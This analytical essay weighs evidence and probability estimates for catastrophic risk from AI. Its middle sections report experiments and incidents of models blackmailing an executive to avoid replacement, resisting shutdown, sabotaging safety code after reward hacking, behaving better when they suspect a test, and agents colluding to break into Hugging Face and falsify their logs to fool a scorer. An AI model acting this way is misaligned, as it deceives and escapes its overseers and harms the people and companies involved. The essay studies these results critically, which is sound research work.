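The affirmative case is about systems that do not exist yet, and its main ideas are older than the systems people now use. Omohundro described his chess robot in 2008 and Bostrom stated his two theses in 2012, years before anyone had built a large language model. Nielsen, writing in 2025, excludes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from his discussion because he is concerned with superintelligence. But present systems are the only ones researchers can test, so people on both sides cite them. Some point to a model that blackmailed an executive in an experiment, and others point to the millions of harmless conversations people have with AI every day.

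### Three kinds of claim

Present AI systems matter to the argument mainly if it includes the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe within the next few decades, because developers would have to get from present systems to dangerous ones in that time. The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe someday depends on almost nothing about present systems. The table sorts common claims about present systems by what they contribute to the argument for a possible catastrophe within the next few decades.

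| Claim about present systems | Premise it touches | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities keep growing | Capable, goal-pursuing systems will be built | Needed |
| Training shapes goals without specifying them | Their goals will differ from what people want | Needed |
| Nobody can yet verify a system's goals reliably | Their goals will differ; people will fail to keep control | Needed |
| Models exploit flawed rewards | Their goals will differ from what people want | Evidence, not required |
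| Models deceive users or developers | Their goals will differ; people will fail to keep control | Evidence, not required |
| Models resist shutdown | Such systems will seek power | Evidence, not required |
| Models are conscious | None | Irrelevant |
| Models hate people | None | Irrelevant |
| Models are dangerous today | None | Irrelevant |

If capabilities stopped growing at their 2026 level, the systems Carlsmith describes might not arrive for a very long time. If developers could write a goal into a model the way they write a password rule into a website, the model would have the wrong goal only if they wrote down the wrong one. If they could read a model's goals reliably, they could discard dangerous models before release, though a careless company might not check. On the evidence so far, capabilities are still growing, and developers still train models by adjusting them until they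 behave well, without writing the goals down. It is harder to tell whether anyone can verify which goals this training produces, and several of the experiments below bear on that question.

Deception, reward exploitation and resistance to shutdown in present models are evidence for the premises about goals and control. If present models never deceived anyone, those premises would be less probable, but the argument could still hold, because weak systems may lack the ability or the opportunity to do what stronger ones would.

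A planner can harm people who are in its way without having conscious experience or malice, so the claims about these are marked irrelevant. The claim that models are dangerous today is also marked irrelevant, because the core argument does not require it. Showing that GPT-6 Astra could not take over the world therefore establishes only what most proponents already accept. But a disaster caused by a present model would be evidence for several premises, and what criminals can do with present models matters to the argument from misuse.

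### The evidence in 2023

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, written as language models were becoming widely used, Hadshar (2023) graded the evidence for misaligned power-seeking. She reviewed the literature, compiled a database of examples and interviewed six AI researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk. She notes that she did not interview any sceptics.

Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems meet objectives as literally specified without doing what the designers wanted. One agent, trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. A healthcare system in real use was trained to predict costs as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals spent less on Black patients, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients who were in fact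 no sicker. None of the examples was catastrophic, and she thought it unclear whether the problem would ever become that serious.

The evidence for goal misgeneralisation was weaker. Every example came from a demonstration, often with crude differences between training and testing. Nobody could tell whether the system had learned a wrong goal or a rule of thumb that stopped working.

She thought power-seeking had strong theoretical support, but she knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power because its goals were misaligned. Some language models had expressed a wish for power when questioned, but they might only have been imitating text from their training. One interviewee guessed that conceptual arguments made up 60% of the reasons for concern and empirical examples 40%, but admitted to having no basis for the figures.

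Hadshar called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive". Her rating of the theory of power-seeking now looks generous. She relied partly on the theorem by Turner and colleagues, and Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney have since given good reasons to doubt how far it applies to trained systems. But the experimental evidence has grown a great deal.

### Blackmail, bad code and cheating

The best-known experiment is *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models blackmailed him even when the planned replacement was the only pressure on them. Explicit instructions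 not to cause harm reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

The researchers had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, and they said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. In a version that let Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials where it concluded the situation was real and in about 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested. The model may behave better when it expects to be watched. But the researchers did not assign trials to these groups at random, so something else could explain part of the difference.

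The blackmail experiment shows what models will do under pressure, but reveals little about where such behaviour comes from. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) looked at one possible source by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. Afterwards the model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a broader set. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples had requested the same kind of code for a security class.

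The comparison with the security class makes this a strong experiment because it shows that the flawed code alone was not enough to produce the result. The model seems to have learned something closer to a character, an assistant that would secretly give people bad code. This fits Amodei's suggestion that models acquire personas from human writing. But someone had to supply 6,000 bad examples, and the model only gave written answers rather than taking actions.

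In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect from more ordinary training. They gave a model documents about ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it started to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. In 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for AI safety research. Further training for good conduct in conversations made the model behave well there, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

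They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated. Apparently cheating led to other misconduct mainly when the model had learned to treat cheating as misconduct.

This result is good evidence that training shapes goals without specifying them, since a flaw in the reward for programming affected how the model behaved towards safety research. It is also evidence that developers can find such problems and greatly reduce them, which counts against the argument. The researchers chose tasks they knew were flawed and taught the model about cheating in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by accident.

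### Shutdown and conflicting instructions

Resistance to shutdown is the behaviour closest to what Omohundro predicted. The non-profit Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sometimes prevented it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every test.

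Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, the team repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter standard, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. A warning that it must allow the shutdown raised this to 84%. When the team stated that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, compliance reached 100%, and it stayed there when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. The same wording worked for o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished the problems.

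This is strong evidence against the idea that these models have a survival instinct, which should have been most visible when they faced being wiped. It doesn't prove that they never resist. If a model resisted in 0.3% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one case in 1,000 runs would be

1 − 0.997^1,000 ≈ 95%,

so a run of 1,000 without any resistance makes higher rates unlikely but leaves lower ones open. Google DeepMind's researchers say themselves that resistance might reappear in a modified test. The model also often wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so it may not have taken the threat seriously.

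*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended Palisade's work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told not to. The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal in these trials too. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared among the operator's standing instructions than when it came from the user.

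A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the researchers had missed the point, because instrumental convergence doesn't require the model to value survival. On the commenter's account, the model reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and in the clarified version a plain order outweighed that reasoning. Another participant replied that this convergence is narrow, tied to one task in one situation, and gives no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

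Both seem right. The experiments show that an unfinished task can give a model a reason to resist, and that a clear instruction often overcomes it. This supports Thorstad's Goal Realization and, to a small extent, Goal Pursuit, but it falls far short of establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The important question is whether clear instructions will still prevent resistance when tasks last for months and none of them covers the situation.

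Later results are mixed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once the prompts stopped stressing how important the goal was, and that businesses almost never use prompts with that emphasis. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left out that emphasis, and in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown of another AI system that it had worked well with. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* reports full compliance in simple scenarios without conflicting goals. Rates that range from almost zero to almost 100% reflect the set-up more than any stable trait of the model, and they make it difficult to predict what would happen in an untested set-up.

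### What researchers on apes got wrong

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that research on AI scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) is repeating some of the mistakes made in research on ape language in the 1970s. The paper is by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the 1970s several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, people took this for a new phrase. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

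Critics complain that the field relies on anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

They also object that many studies lack proper controls. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This is hardly evidence that models hide their abilities, because they were following instructions. In another, the researchers counted unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to cheat, when they might just have been bad moves. (The same study also found o3 trying to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating.)

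The most important criticism from Summerfield and colleagues is that a cover story can make a model's response to conflicting instructions look like a bid for survival. If a model is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, nobody is alarmed when it wavers between them. Many scheming experiments also give a model two conflicting instructions, but one of them involves a shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues add that a model's behavior when playing a blackmailer in a contrived story may be as poor a guide to its conduct elsewhere as an actor's performance as a gangster is to the actor's.

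This criticism seriously weakens the blackmail experiment as evidence of how often models would blackmail anyone. It applies less to *Emergent Misalignment*, which had a control group. Some research has also improved since then. Schlatter and colleagues ran a very large number of trials with many variations of the prompt, and published their results in a peer-reviewed journal. The comparison with actors is also less reassuring for agents than for chatbots, because a model that controls a real bank account while playing a swindler can take real money even if it is only acting.

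Summerfield and colleagues say that the risk of scheming deserves to be taken seriously, which is why they want better experiments. They list reasons why scheming is possible in principle, including badly specified rewards and the many human schemes described in training data. In Pollock's terms, their criticism undercuts the evidence but does not rebut the conclusion.

### Whether training can remove the problem

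Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train two models not to scheme. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught o3 and o4-mini principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information, and had the models reason about those principles before acting. In 26 evaluations unlike the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

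The thirtyfold reduction is impressive, and it carried over to situations the models had not seen. The remaining 0.4% could still matter for a model that carries out millions of tasks, but the rate in ordinary work should be lower because the researchers designed the tests to elicit the behavior.

The main difficulty is interpreting the improvement, because after the training the models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this belief affected the results, with the models taking fewer covert actions when they thought someone was testing them than when they did not. Some of the reduction may therefore come from the models recognizing tests better, and nobody knows how much.

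In any behavioural test, a capable model may behave well only because it can tell that it is being tested. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. Researchers need either a way to read a model's goals directly or an incident that nobody planned as a test of its honesty.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Such an incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems.

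OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a way to communicate in the process. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. They divided up the work, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

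The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small and obvious trials. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026), a shorter summary, reports that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

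In one respect this is better evidence than any of the experiments, because nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into misconduct, and the company they attacked was real. Conflicting instructions don't explain the attack well, because agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. It is a clear case of systems exploiting a reward, and of gaining access and information as a means to an end, which Hadshar could not find in 2023. It also somewhat supports the premise that people will fail to keep control. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and compromising an internal system in early July, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

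The incident is weaker evidence of a catastrophic mismatch in goals. The agents were trying to pass a test and, as far as anyone knows, had no plans beyond that. They had also been assigned hacking tasks, though against other targets. Most of the activity came from a single internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5%. At least one agent refused, and *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* quotes the reasoning in which it called the activity malicious.

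The investigation's agreed scope left out the questions that matter most for the affirmative case: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and a commenter on LessWrong objected to these terms. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to have AI agents read much of them, and the agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

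### If every laboratory result were an artefact

Some premises would lose much more support than others if the results of every experiment on misbehaving models turned out to be artefacts of the set-up. That would mean that the blackmail was role play, the resistance to shutdown was confusion, and the spread from cheating to sabotage happens only in specially arranged training.

The premise that people will build capable systems would be just as strong, because it depends on capability trends and commercial demand. The premise about failing to keep control would be only slightly weaker, because it rests mainly on competition between companies, the disadvantages of caution and the record of institutions.

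The premise about goals would lose its best evidence that a small flaw in training can spread into general misconduct. The older evidence of reward misspecification would remain, some of it from systems in real use, such as the one that underestimated how sick Black patients were. Checking a model's goals would also still be difficult. The loss therefore seems moderate, and it might be smaller than it looks, because if years of careful experiments had produced only artefacts, we would have less reason to trust the reassuring experiments too.

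The power-seeking premise would lose the most support without the experiments, because it would have only the disputed theory and the attack on Hugging Face behind it. How far a person's confidence should fall depends on how much the experiments had raised it. Suppose someone gave the premise a probability of 40% on theoretical grounds. If she thought the experiments doubled the odds, she would have reached 57%. If she thought they multiplied the odds by ten, she would have reached 87%. Without the experiments, she should go back to 40% in either case.

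### If present models were well aligned

Suppose instead that present models have the goals their developers intended. The July incident makes this hard to believe of every model, but it may be true of many. We would still need to know whether it would also be true of much more capable systems, and how we had found out that it was true of present ones.

Good behaviour is evidence of good goals only so far as a system with bad goals would have behaved differently. Say that a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, that an aligned model never misbehaves, and that a misaligned one would by now have misbehaved noticeably with probability *d*. If nobody has noticed anything, the probability that the model is aligned is

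1/(2 − *d*).

This is about 91% when *d* is 90%, but only 53%, hardly better than before, when *d* is 10%. A weak model that hides its aims badly has a high *d*, so its good record is substantial evidence. For a very capable model that expects observation, *d* may be low, and an equally good record is much weaker evidence.

Even real alignment might not last. A system that has behaved well for years is probably aligned, but nobody has seen how it would act with far more power. Training may also change. Developers who want agents to work for months will have to reward them for results over months, and people will find it harder to judge whether that work was done properly. Hadshar cites a study in which more capable agents, given a flawed reward, departed further from the intended goal than less capable ones, in some cases quite suddenly.

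There are also good reasons for optimism. Developers mostly build each generation by modifying methods that worked on the last. Aligned models could help people check their successors, which would raise *d*. The experiments on cheating and covert action also show that researchers can reduce some problems by a large factor soon after finding them. Alignment in present models would therefore be good evidence about the next generation, but much weaker evidence about systems far beyond human ability.

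### Whether anything could count against the case

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, complain that nothing seems to count against the case for doom as Yudkowsky and Soares present it. The three critics say that Yudkowsky and Soares treat misbehavior by models as confirmation of alien drives and good behavior as playing a role. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office. It's possible, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

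They also argue that the usual examples of misbehaviour count against the case for serious risk. People also blackmail, flatter, cheat and express antisemitism, which suggests that models have learned human drives. They add that developers have made models far more controllable since GPT-1 by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them, without a single great solution to alignment.

The complaint about role-playing is fair, and we can state it precisely. A person's present credence has to equal the average of the credences she might hold after an observation, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose she gives a premise 30%, thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a new model will resist shutdown in a good test, and would raise her credence to 40% if it did. If the model complies, her credence *x* must satisfy

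0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × *x* = 30%,

so it has to fall to about 27%. Anyone who treats resistance as support must treat compliance as a point against, if only a small one. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that compliance from a chatbot is nearly certain on any theory and so means very little, but then they cannot make much of its absence either.

The cookie comparison is weaker. We trust coworkers because we know a great deal about people, including how rarely they poison one another, and nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligent systems. A commenter on the essay pointed out that preferences need not be alien to be dangerous, since an ordinary selfish person with superhuman abilities could be a disaster. The weakest premise about goals that is sufficient for the argument does not require alien minds either.

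Other commenters replied that the argument is logical rather than empirical, so asking for data misses the point. This may be true of the orthogonality thesis, but how training shapes goals, how often systems seek power and how well institutions respond are all questions of fact. Once the case is divided into premises, observations can count against each of them:

- **People will build capable, goal-pursuing systems.** This would be less likely if the measures of capability stayed flat for several years while spending kept rising, if customers abandoned agents for narrow tools, or if states agreed on limits and enforced them.
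- **Their goals will differ from what people want.** Suppose researchers planted hidden goals in some models, and other researchers, not knowing which, found every one of them by looking inside. If they then examined ordinary models and found nothing, the premise would be much weaker. It would also lose support if accidental wrong goals became rarer and milder as models grew more capable.
- **Such systems will seek power.** It would count against this if agents on long tasks regularly passed up real chances to gain money, access or computing power that would have helped them, without instructions to do so and without any sign that they suspected a test.
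- **People will fail to keep control.** Confidence in this should fall if developers caught serious misbehaviour within hours, fixed causes as well as symptoms, and held back profitable models that outside auditors doubted, and if they kept doing so for years under competition.

Some of this is already happening on a small scale. The results on covert action count modestly against the premise about goals. The pauses of 2026 count against the premise about control, though OpenAI's slowness to act on the warnings before the attack supports that premise. The observation about power-seeking will be the hardest to make, because as models get better at recognising tests, researchers will find it harder to learn how they behave when they don't detect one.

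## From premises to a probability

A person can find every premise of an argument plausible and still doubt its conclusion. Each premise holds in only some of the futures where the earlier ones hold, so the premises are usually much less likely to all be true than any one of them is.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith gave his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. To see what these figures mean, imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. APS systems become feasible by 2070 in 650 of them. People have strong incentives to build them in 80% of those 650, which leaves 520. In 208, safe systems turn out to be much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. In 135, systems seeking power do more than a trillion dollars of damage. In 54 they go on to disempower nearly everyone, and in 51 this is an existential catastrophe.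 The overall estimate is therefore

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Multiplication magnifies small differences. Someone who gave each of the first five premises a probability ten percentage points higher, and was certain of the sixth, would get about 13%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his best guess moved between 1% and 10% partly with his mood. The figure is more useful for finding where people disagree than for deciding between, say, 5% and 8%.

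In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no reason. His later essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* describes a change that may be relevant. For years he had found the argument fairly convincing without feeling afraid, and had taken this as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He came to trust that sign less, since people can know about a real danger without feeling it. Young men who enlist, for example, may know that some of their friends will die, but many don't feel it until they reach the trenches.

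The essay also offers a useful rule that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double. For example, anyone who sees a 60% chance of ending up at 10% should already be at 6% or more. By this rule, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that he had at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%. His estimate rose a lot, but not enough to show that the first one was careless.

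Progress in AI can account for much of a rise like this. For someone who has become certain of the first two premises but still agrees with Carlsmith's 2021 figures for the rest, the estimate is

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%.

Nobody could be certain of those premises in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, so this probably doesn't fully explain his change of mind. By late 2026 the evidence for both is much stronger, and a reader who accepts them would arrive at roughly twice his original figure without any new worry about goals or power.

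### Where the superforecasters disagree

Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events. Carlsmith's employer funded Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have a group of them review his report and estimate the probability of each premise. Carlsmith published their final figures, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table also shows the running product, the probability that all the premises up to that point are true.

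| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Running product, Carlsmith | Running product, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. Nearly everyone permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
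| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the early premises. They thought it twice as likely as he did that people would have strong incentives to build dangerous planners and find safe ones much harder to make. They differed from him more over what would happen next, especially over premise 5, to which they gave an eighth of his 40% probability. Using his figure for that premise alone would raise the product of their probabilities from 0.2% to 1.7%. Their main disagreement is therefore over whether people would recover from a very costly failure, and experiments with present models provide little evidence about that.

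Premise 6, that a future without human control would be a catastrophe, matters too, but Carlsmith points out that it is largely a question of ethics. A good record of forecasting elections doesn't give someone special authority on it.

When the superforecasters estimated the whole scenario, their median was 1%, five times the product in the table. This gap can arise even if each forecaster was consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people estimate two premises. Ann gives them 10% and 90%, Bob gives them 90% and 10%, and Cara gives 10% to both. Ann and Bob each get an overall probability of 9%, and Cara gets 1%, so the median is 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and the product of those medians is 1%.

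They were also more concerned about the longer run. They put the chance of AGI arriving by 2070 at 40% and, if it did, the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Together, these imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. The reviewers' written arguments had not persuaded him, superforecasters have a less proven record on questions about distant decades, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He accepted that he had to lower it somewhat, since he would have become more confident if their figures had been higher. That seems right, although he could reasonably have lowered his estimate for premise 5 further. He gives no evidence for that premise that the superforecasters lacked, and how institutions respond to a crisis is closer to their usual subjects than machine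 learning is.

### Whether a long chain biases the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look improbable by dividing it into many steps, giving each a moderate-looking probability, and multiplying them. If each step gets 80%, the same event comes out at 26% when divided into six steps and 7% when divided into twelve.

Nothing is wrong with the multiplication, but people tend to get the inputs wrong. Carlsmith lists three ways this can happen:

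- They fail to imagine that the earlier premises are true. A football club that reaches the final of a cup has probably turned out to be better than people thought in the first round, so its chance in the final is better than it looked then.
- They are reluctant to give any premise 98% or 99%, so each added premise lowers the total whether or not it adds any real doubt.
- They forget that the conclusion can come true even if a premise is false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives.

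Carlsmith accepts the last point and says he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking that don't fit his premises. To test for the other biases, he rewrote the argument with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it as a prediction that things will go well, and got about 95%. He acknowledges that this is a weak test, because he already knew which answer would agree with his first one.

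Nate Soares used the shorter version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and gave its three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was too low, partly because he might have committed the multiple stage fallacy himself. Both men used the same three premises, so the gap between 5% and 77% comes from their disagreement about the world rather than from the number of premises. Soares expects that if such systems arrive by 2070, people will almost certainly fail to make them safe, and most of his hope is that there is more time than he thinks.

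Other critics object to the chain for the opposite reason. Any step in the story can fail, yet each added detail makes the story easier to picture and so more convincing than it should be. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt. The whole picture strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions generally turn out to be wrong. Shortening the argument would not remove this problem, because a single premise such as "AI will take over" still depends on everything that would have to happen first.

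Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objects that listing the steps to catastrophe makes safety look like the default. He would rather ask how humanity could make catastrophe extremely unlikely, which also takes several steps. Researchers might have to find an alignment method, careless developers would have to adopt it, and it would have to keep working as systems improved. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is 51%, and someone who framed the question this way might end up far more pessimistic than Carlsmith.

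Neither starting point is neutral, so a sensible precaution is to estimate the probability of catastrophe and the probability of safety separately, some time apart, and check whether they add up to 100%. If the total is 60% or 130%, some of the figures have to change.

Extreme probabilities for single premises deserve as much suspicion as long chains. Thorstad, who also reviewed the report, gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 0.5%, and his overall estimate was one in five million. A person is justified in giving 0.1% only if they should expect to be wrong just once in a thousand such judgements, and few people have shown that accuracy about new technology.

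### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues ask instead how humanity would survive. They start from an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean capable of threatening humanity's survival, and "destroy" covers near-extinction and the loss of any meaningful control over one's own life as well as extinction. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and they describe four main ways this could happen:

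- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and nobody ever manages to build such systems.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to them.
- **Alignment:** the systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some systems do want to destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

They treat these as four layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese laid on top of one another. A danger gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the probabilities that each layer works, given that the earlier ones failed, then

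P(destruction) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄).

If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. At 90% each it is 0.1⁴ = 0.01%, and at 10% each it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The pessimist's figure for the risk is 6,561 times the optimist's, although they never differ by more than a factor of nine about any one layer. (The paper applies this ratio to the chance of survival by mistake. The optimist thinks survival only about three times as likely as the pessimist does.)

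Survival stories shift the burden of proof more than they change the mathematics. Each premise is that one layer fails, and the calculation multiplies four probabilities where Carlsmith multiplies six. But anyone who tries to say which layer will work will find it harder to dismiss the danger as speculative. Alignment in this sense does not require benevolent machines, since a system interested only in pure mathematics would be safe enough. But Cappelen and colleagues argue that if such systems ignored people and left for space, companies would go back to building systems they could use. Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist, and a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 95% over 3,000 years. Because the paper's estimates cover a much longer period, they are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's for 2070.

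Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, they argue, anyone who wants a risk below 5% must give alignment and oversight together at least 75%. This is less demanding than it sounds, because someone who gives alignment 60%, and oversight 50% if alignment fails, already has 80% for the two together and a total risk of 4%. The result also depends on the number of layers. They mention "other survival stories" that could be added, and a fifth layer with a 50% chance would halve the 6.25%. Their argument does show that a risk as low as 0.01% requires great confidence in at least one layer, but it does not rule out 2% or 3%.

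### When the layers fail together

The formula is correct only if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. Like the checkpoints for stopping a dangerous system, the layers may share a weakness. If they do, estimating each probability from today's conditions understates the risk.

An arms race between states could be such a cause. It would make a ban harder to agree, leave less time for alignment, and tempt governments to use systems that nobody could oversee. Suppose that a race is 50% likely. Without one, a ban, alignment and oversight each have an 80% chance of working, and with one, each has only 20%. Seen from today, each has a 50% chance, so if a technical plateau also has a 50% chance, the risk appears to be 6.25%. But the chance that the other three all fail is

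0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 26%,

and the true risk is half of that, 13%. The calculation comes out right if we adjust the figures as we go. The failure of a ban makes it likelier that there is a race, so alignment then has only a 32% chance of working, and if that fails too, oversight has about 24%.

One layer of safety can also make another less likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the device and destroys humanity. The story is contrived and doesn't justify letting a city be destroyed, but it shows why adding a safeguard may lower the total risk by less than the formula suggests.

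### Adding separate routes

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse obedient AI, and those in which they lose their influence gradually. These routes add to the total, but their probabilities cannot simply be summed. For two routes A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

With invented figures of 10% for misaligned systems, 5% for a permanent seizure of power by people, 5% for gradual disempowerment and 2% for misuse, the sum is 22%. If the routes were independent, the chance of at least one would be

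1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 20%.

If the three smaller dangers arose only in futures where misaligned systems would cause a catastrophe anyway, the total would be 10%. Adding the probabilities is obviously a mistake when the figures are larger, since three routes at 40% each would sum to 120%.

The probabilities of different routes to catastrophe can be added if each is the chance that its route causes a catastrophe before any other does, because only one can come first. But people rarely estimate them that way. Someone estimating the risk from misuse will probably picture a world in which nothing else has gone wrong yet. Lifland's figures seem to allow for overlap. He gave Carlsmith's scenario a 30% chance, and any existential catastrophe brought about by AI about 35–40%.

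### What surveys of opinion add

Surveys give lower figures than Soares or Lifland, but their results vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at 2.1%, and the median specialist put it at 12%. Both groups thought extinction from any cause was less likely. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, Toby Ord's estimate of 16% was about 16 times the superforecasters' and 2.5 times the specialists'. The essay, by a writer who had put extinction from AI alone at 33%, describes the gap between the two groups as strange.

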